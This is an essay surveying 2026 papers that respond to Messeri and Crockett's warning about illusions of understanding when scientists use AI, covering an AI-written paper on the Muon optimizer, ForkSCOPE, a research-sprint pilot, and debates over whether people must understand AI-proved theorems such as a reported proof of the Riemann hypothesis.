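An AI system wrote almost all of *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, and the only section written by humans cites Messeri and Crockett's warning. Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) published the paper to test the system and to report on Muon, a method of training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights along many directions at once, some by much more than others. Muon keeps the directions but makes every adjustment the same size. The system proved theorems about Muon and ran small experiments, and the paper concludes that Muon helps in some settings but not others.

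In their own section, Beneventano and colleagues write that AI assistance "can make a project appear more settled than it is", and cite all three illusions. They pair these with "closure failure", in which a manuscript's wording treats a claim as settled before anyone has properly verified it. To guard against these problems, they inspected by hand the theorem statements, links between proofs, numerical summaries, experimental logs and claims of novelty. They also told the system to weaken or remove claims with thin evidence, and asked specialists for criticism.

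These are sensible checks against claiming too much. They do less against an illusion of understanding, because someone can confirm that a proof is logically consistent and still not see why the theorem is true. Beneventano and colleagues don't report testing their understanding, for example by explaining the main theorem to a colleague without the manuscript. They did keep more of the work than they suggest on the title page, where they say that humans thought of nothing outside their own section. People chose the research questions, asked for a fair comparison with a rival method in the first prompt, and reviewed each draft before the next round.

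In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) built a safeguard for data analysis, where researchers can make many defensible choices with the same data. In a well-known study, 29 teams used one dataset to ask whether soccer referees give more red cards to players of colour. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 would mean no difference. AI agents can now produce hundreds of such analyses, more than people want to read. ForkSCOPE uses language models to find the points where the analyses diverge, and links each point to the code behind it so a person can check it. From 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones, it found 317 such points, 17 of them both common and contested.

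Balaji and colleagues cite the Perspective and two other works as "reviews" which caution that delegating to AI first can obscure uncertainty and reduce human control. This description fits the Perspective only loosely, since Messeri and Crockett reviewed hopes for AI in science and worried mainly that scientists would misjudge their own understanding.

The study's results are more relevant to Messeri and Crockett's argument than its citation of their paper is. The researchers who generated the AI analyses had sorted the agents' decisions into a fixed list of categories, and a third of the decisions did not fit. Anyone who relied on the list alone could have believed they had covered all the choices when they had covered only those on the list. This closely resembles the illusion of exploratory breadth, although the limits came from a list rather than an AI tool.

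Those researchers had also found that AI agents' conclusions varied about as much as human teams' did, and that the choice of model and persona affected the agents' conclusions. So using AI doesn't necessarily make every analysis alike. But the agents all received the same question, so the finding can't show whether AI narrows the range of questions scientists ask.

ForkSCOPE also depends on AI to do the reading. When Balaji and colleagues swapped one Claude model for another, the measured rate of decisions that appear in the code but not in the written report roughly doubled, and they have not yet established which rate is more accurate. A person who inspects the map could therefore run the same risk of trusting AI output too much.

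### Neighbouring problems

Teams can fail to examine AI's output even when they have no illusion of understanding it. Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, list the Perspective among the works closest to theirs and add mechanisms that operate in groups. They gave twelve researchers, in three teams, 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with tools such as Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. Observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one output as it was and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision about the other 27. Sankaran and Banerjee call this a "consumption bottleneck", in which AI produces material faster than a team can evaluate it. They also describe "silos", in which each person works privately with an AI and teammates can't see the work behind the results. In one team, Claude drafted a summary of hypotheses with unexplained acronyms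 that other members struggled to follow.

The pilot had no comparison team without AI, and the observers may have been too busy to record every decision. But two teams said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting", and one stopped using AI to design its experiment after about half an hour. They knew they weren't evaluating the output properly, so another hour would probably have helped them more than a warning about illusions.

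In *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, Jing (2026) also explicitly sets aside the illusions that Messeri and Crockett describe and asks what should be on the public record. Jing illustrates why with an imagined historical report in which every citation is genuine and every fact checks out, but the central causal claim merely repeats an earlier historian's without dealing with the primary sources that count against it. If a journal or database then lists the report as an established interpretation, something has gone wrong even if nobody involved overrates their own understanding. For Jing, readers should be able to go back to the materials, see how counterexamples changed the judgment, learn what would lead to its withdrawal, and find someone who answers for it.

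This is a useful refinement, partly because records are easier to inspect than beliefs. In a different dispute, Devezer and Buzbas had objected that individuals can be limited while science as a whole works well. Jing describes the reverse, where institutions go wrong although no individual is deceived. But the argument is conceptual, and Jing doesn't estimate how often this happens.

The astronomer Yuan-Sen Ting and the philosophers Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) accept one part of the warning but are less worried about another. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, they cite Messeri and Crockett for the risk that researchers drift towards whatever AI makes easy. Scientists judge which ideas are worth pursuing partly by how much time and effort they take, though they often leave such criteria unspoken. If AI cuts a project from months to days, the project looks more attractive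 although its question is no more important. A monoculture of knowing could begin this way, even if each astronomer chooses reasonably.

Ting and colleagues favour a "pragmatic" view of understanding, in which it comes in degrees and consists of skill in using knowledge and tools to reach scientific aims reliably. They point out that two decades ago some astronomers dismissed colleagues who relied on computer simulations as not doing real theory. Astronomers now accept simulations, and AI models may become accepted in the same way. On the pragmatic view, the scientist with the 97% accurate model might understand X to some degree, provided they know where the model works and where it fails.

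The parallel is imperfect because astronomers build their simulations from physics they already know, such as gravity, so they have something to reason from when a result surprises them. A model that has learned its own patterns from data gives them less to reason from. Ting and colleagues allow for this difference when they ask whether AI tools are opaque in new ways.

### A stretched citation

Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025) assess AI's uses in sustainability research in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, which Google DeepMind partly funded. Their chapter on science communication includes the use of AI to scan thousands of papers on ocean governance for themes that writers can turn into science-fiction scenarios. They present the Perspective as an argument about AI "as applied to science communications", and add that AI could "supercharge the Dunning-Kruger effect", the tendency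 of people with little skill in an area to overestimate their competence.

Messeri and Crockett were writing about research, from reading the literature to judging finished papers. They describe an Oracle that would "digest and communicate scientific knowledge", but the audience they had in mind was scientists. A member of the public who reads a chatbot's summary of a climate report may plausibly overrate their understanding, and some of the experiments in the Perspective used ordinary online participants. Still, applying the argument to the public extends it beyond what the paper claims.

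The Dunning-Kruger effect changes the argument more, because it attributes the problem to a lack of skill and so suggests training as the cure. On Messeri and Crockett's argument, training would not stop a field from narrowing. The warning would better fit another part of the same project, in which Galaz and colleagues used AI to help survey more than 8,500 publications. That use is close to the role Messeri and Crockett call the Oracle.

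### Must people understand what AI discovers?

Some writers reach similar conclusions without citing the paper. In *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, the cosmologist Roberto Trotta (2026) wants scientists to restrain their use of AI to protect academia's main aim of "advancing knowledge for humans". Trotta fears that research students will become little more than prompt engineers and institutions will replace PhD fellowships with cheaper AI agents. The article's eight references do not include Messeri and Crockett's paper.

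Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the 2023 letter to *PNAS* with Messeri and Crockett. Their *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* lists "the illusion of understanding" among the new pitfalls of generative AI, though the text doesn't name Messeri or Crockett. They write that treating AI as a replacement for human understanding misses the point of science. They are much less hopeful than Travis that science will correct itself. Their count of fields affected by leakage had risen from 17 to 30, and they call self-correction "practically nonexistent in our experience".

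Both arguments rely partly on AI's failings. Trotta mentions that the best agents scored below 20% at replicating astrophysics papers, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe a flood of faulty results. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, instead assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, and ask why people should still do science. They cite Messeri and Crockett among the works closest to their own, for the warnings about illusions and monocultures. Messeri and Crockett explain how scientists could lose understanding without noticing, but Heidari and Mohseni have to answer the harder question of why that loss would matter if the answers were right.

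They argue that understanding is valuable in itself, and that people need it to notice and correct failures, including failures of AI. A society that can't understand or contest what its machines do has lost some of its ability to govern itself. Science should therefore, they say, sustain "durable collective human understanding", which means that people can together explain scientific claims, challenge them and teach the next generation to do the same, even if no one person grasps everything. Scientists should delegate a task to AI only if their community keeps those abilities, and accountable people should decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

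Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that scientists have always lost some understanding. Most physicists could not work out the theory behind their instruments themselves, and most researchers leave their statistics to software. If science survived those losses, why should AI be different?

They reply that when individuals stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers, specialists and teachers, whom anyone could question. When AI takes over a task, nobody may be left who has that understanding. They add that earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can carry out the whole research cycle, including the criticism that would expose its mistakes. They contrast AI-generated proofs with Appel and Haken's 1970s proof of the four-colour theorem, which used a computer to check more cases than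 any person could survey. Mathematicians came to accept that proof partly because people had designed the strategy and understood the checking program. An AI-generated proof may come without any strategy that a human understands.

The first part of the reply is stronger. A physicist who can't derive a result can now find someone who can, and that would no longer be true. The second part is weaker in mathematics than in other fields, because people wrote the software that checks AI's proofs, such as the proof language Lean, and can inspect it. In a field without such a checker, scientists who hand over both the research and the criticism to AI are much less able to check the results.

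Heidari and Mohseni would not hold back useful results until somebody understands them. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they could use a drug discovered by AI in the same way once it had passed clinical trials. Under their proposal, though, the paper reporting the drug would label the finding "verified" and not yet "understood". Anyone who relied on it in a later paper would have to say so, and researchers would prioritize explaining the findings whose failure would do the most harm.

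Labels alone would not remove an illusion of understanding, because a scientist who has one will sincerely choose the wrong label. Heidari and Mohseni's partial answer is that colleagues can test a claim of understanding in talks, examinations and replies to reviewers, where authors must defend their work without AI. Their own paper would be a good candidate for such a test, because Heidari discloses that Claude drafted the wording of several passages from points Heidari supplied, including the reply to the objection that understanding is always being lost.

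### When the answer is a theorem

In a talk at the University of Pennsylvania that drew on a joint project with Messeri, Crockett argued that computerized tasks capture only a small part of human behaviour (Ross, 2026, *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines*). Such tasks are often "DEAD" (decontextualized, engineered, anonymized and disembodied). In one, participants receive $10 and choose whether to share it with an anonymous stranger, which is a "narrow sliver" of the ways people can be generous. An AI model that matches people on many DEAD tasks has therefore not matched human cognition.

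Crockett extends the worry about monocultures to research before modern AI. In Crockett's account, researchers first concentrated on the ways minds resemble computers, then came to believe that computers could surpass everything minds do. This history is a good reason to doubt that a model of task performance is a model of people.

It is not a good reason to doubt that AI can do scientists' work. Proving a theorem is about as decontextualized and disembodied as a task can be, but it is real mathematics, not a laboratory substitute. AI now proves major theorems. Heidari and Mohseni note that in October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, many with computer-checkable proofs. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines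 long, according to the headline of a Smithsonian article linked in Neuroskeptic's *AI and Human Self-Understanding* (2026).

Crockett responded to OpenAI's use of AI agents on unsolved problems by quoting a Dartmouth professor: "Just answering the questions is not the point." The professor said that what matters is what it takes to solve a problem and what people learn on the way. This argument fits Heidari and Mohseni's position and, unlike the DEAD critique, doesn't depend on limits to what AI can do.

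In empirical science, results are hard to separate from understanding for long, because a model that nobody understands may fail in new conditions and give scientists a practical reason to find out how it works. A computer-checked proof will not fail in this way, since the theorem is true whether or not anyone knows why, provided the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Mathematics therefore now has the clearest examples of results without understanding. Heidari and Mohseni hold that mathematicians understand such a proof only when they can explain its key ideas, criticize it, reproduce the argument without the machine and extend its methods to new problems.

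Failing to understand a proof is not enough for an illusion of understanding, however, which requires a false belief that one understands it. Messeri and Crockett mentioned mathematics in 2024 as a field where people hoped AI would open new "frontiers". Reading a proof of 17 million lines at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months, so a mathematician is unlikely to think they have grasped it. The illusion seems likelier to arise later, when an AI system supplies a short, readable account of the proof. Mathematicians might find the account convincing and still be unable to use its ideas elsewhere.

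A long proof isn't necessarily beyond human understanding, because proofs written for a computer to check spell out every small step. Such a proof may contain an idea that people can grasp, and AI may help them find it. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain real understanding with AI's help, and they want funders to pay for that work and universities to give credit for it.

Crockett told the audience in Pennsylvania that the US government was working with the technology industry to cut funding for basic research while increasing it for AI. Crockett cited a report by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that laid out a plan to redirect federal research funding from universities to technology companies. Crockett added that Anthropic was offering academics lucrative fellowships to train Claude to reproduce their expertise, and that other companies were paying young people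 to skip college or leave their PhDs. If this continues, there could be fewer people to work out why the new theorems are true, even if every mathematician knows that the work needs doing.
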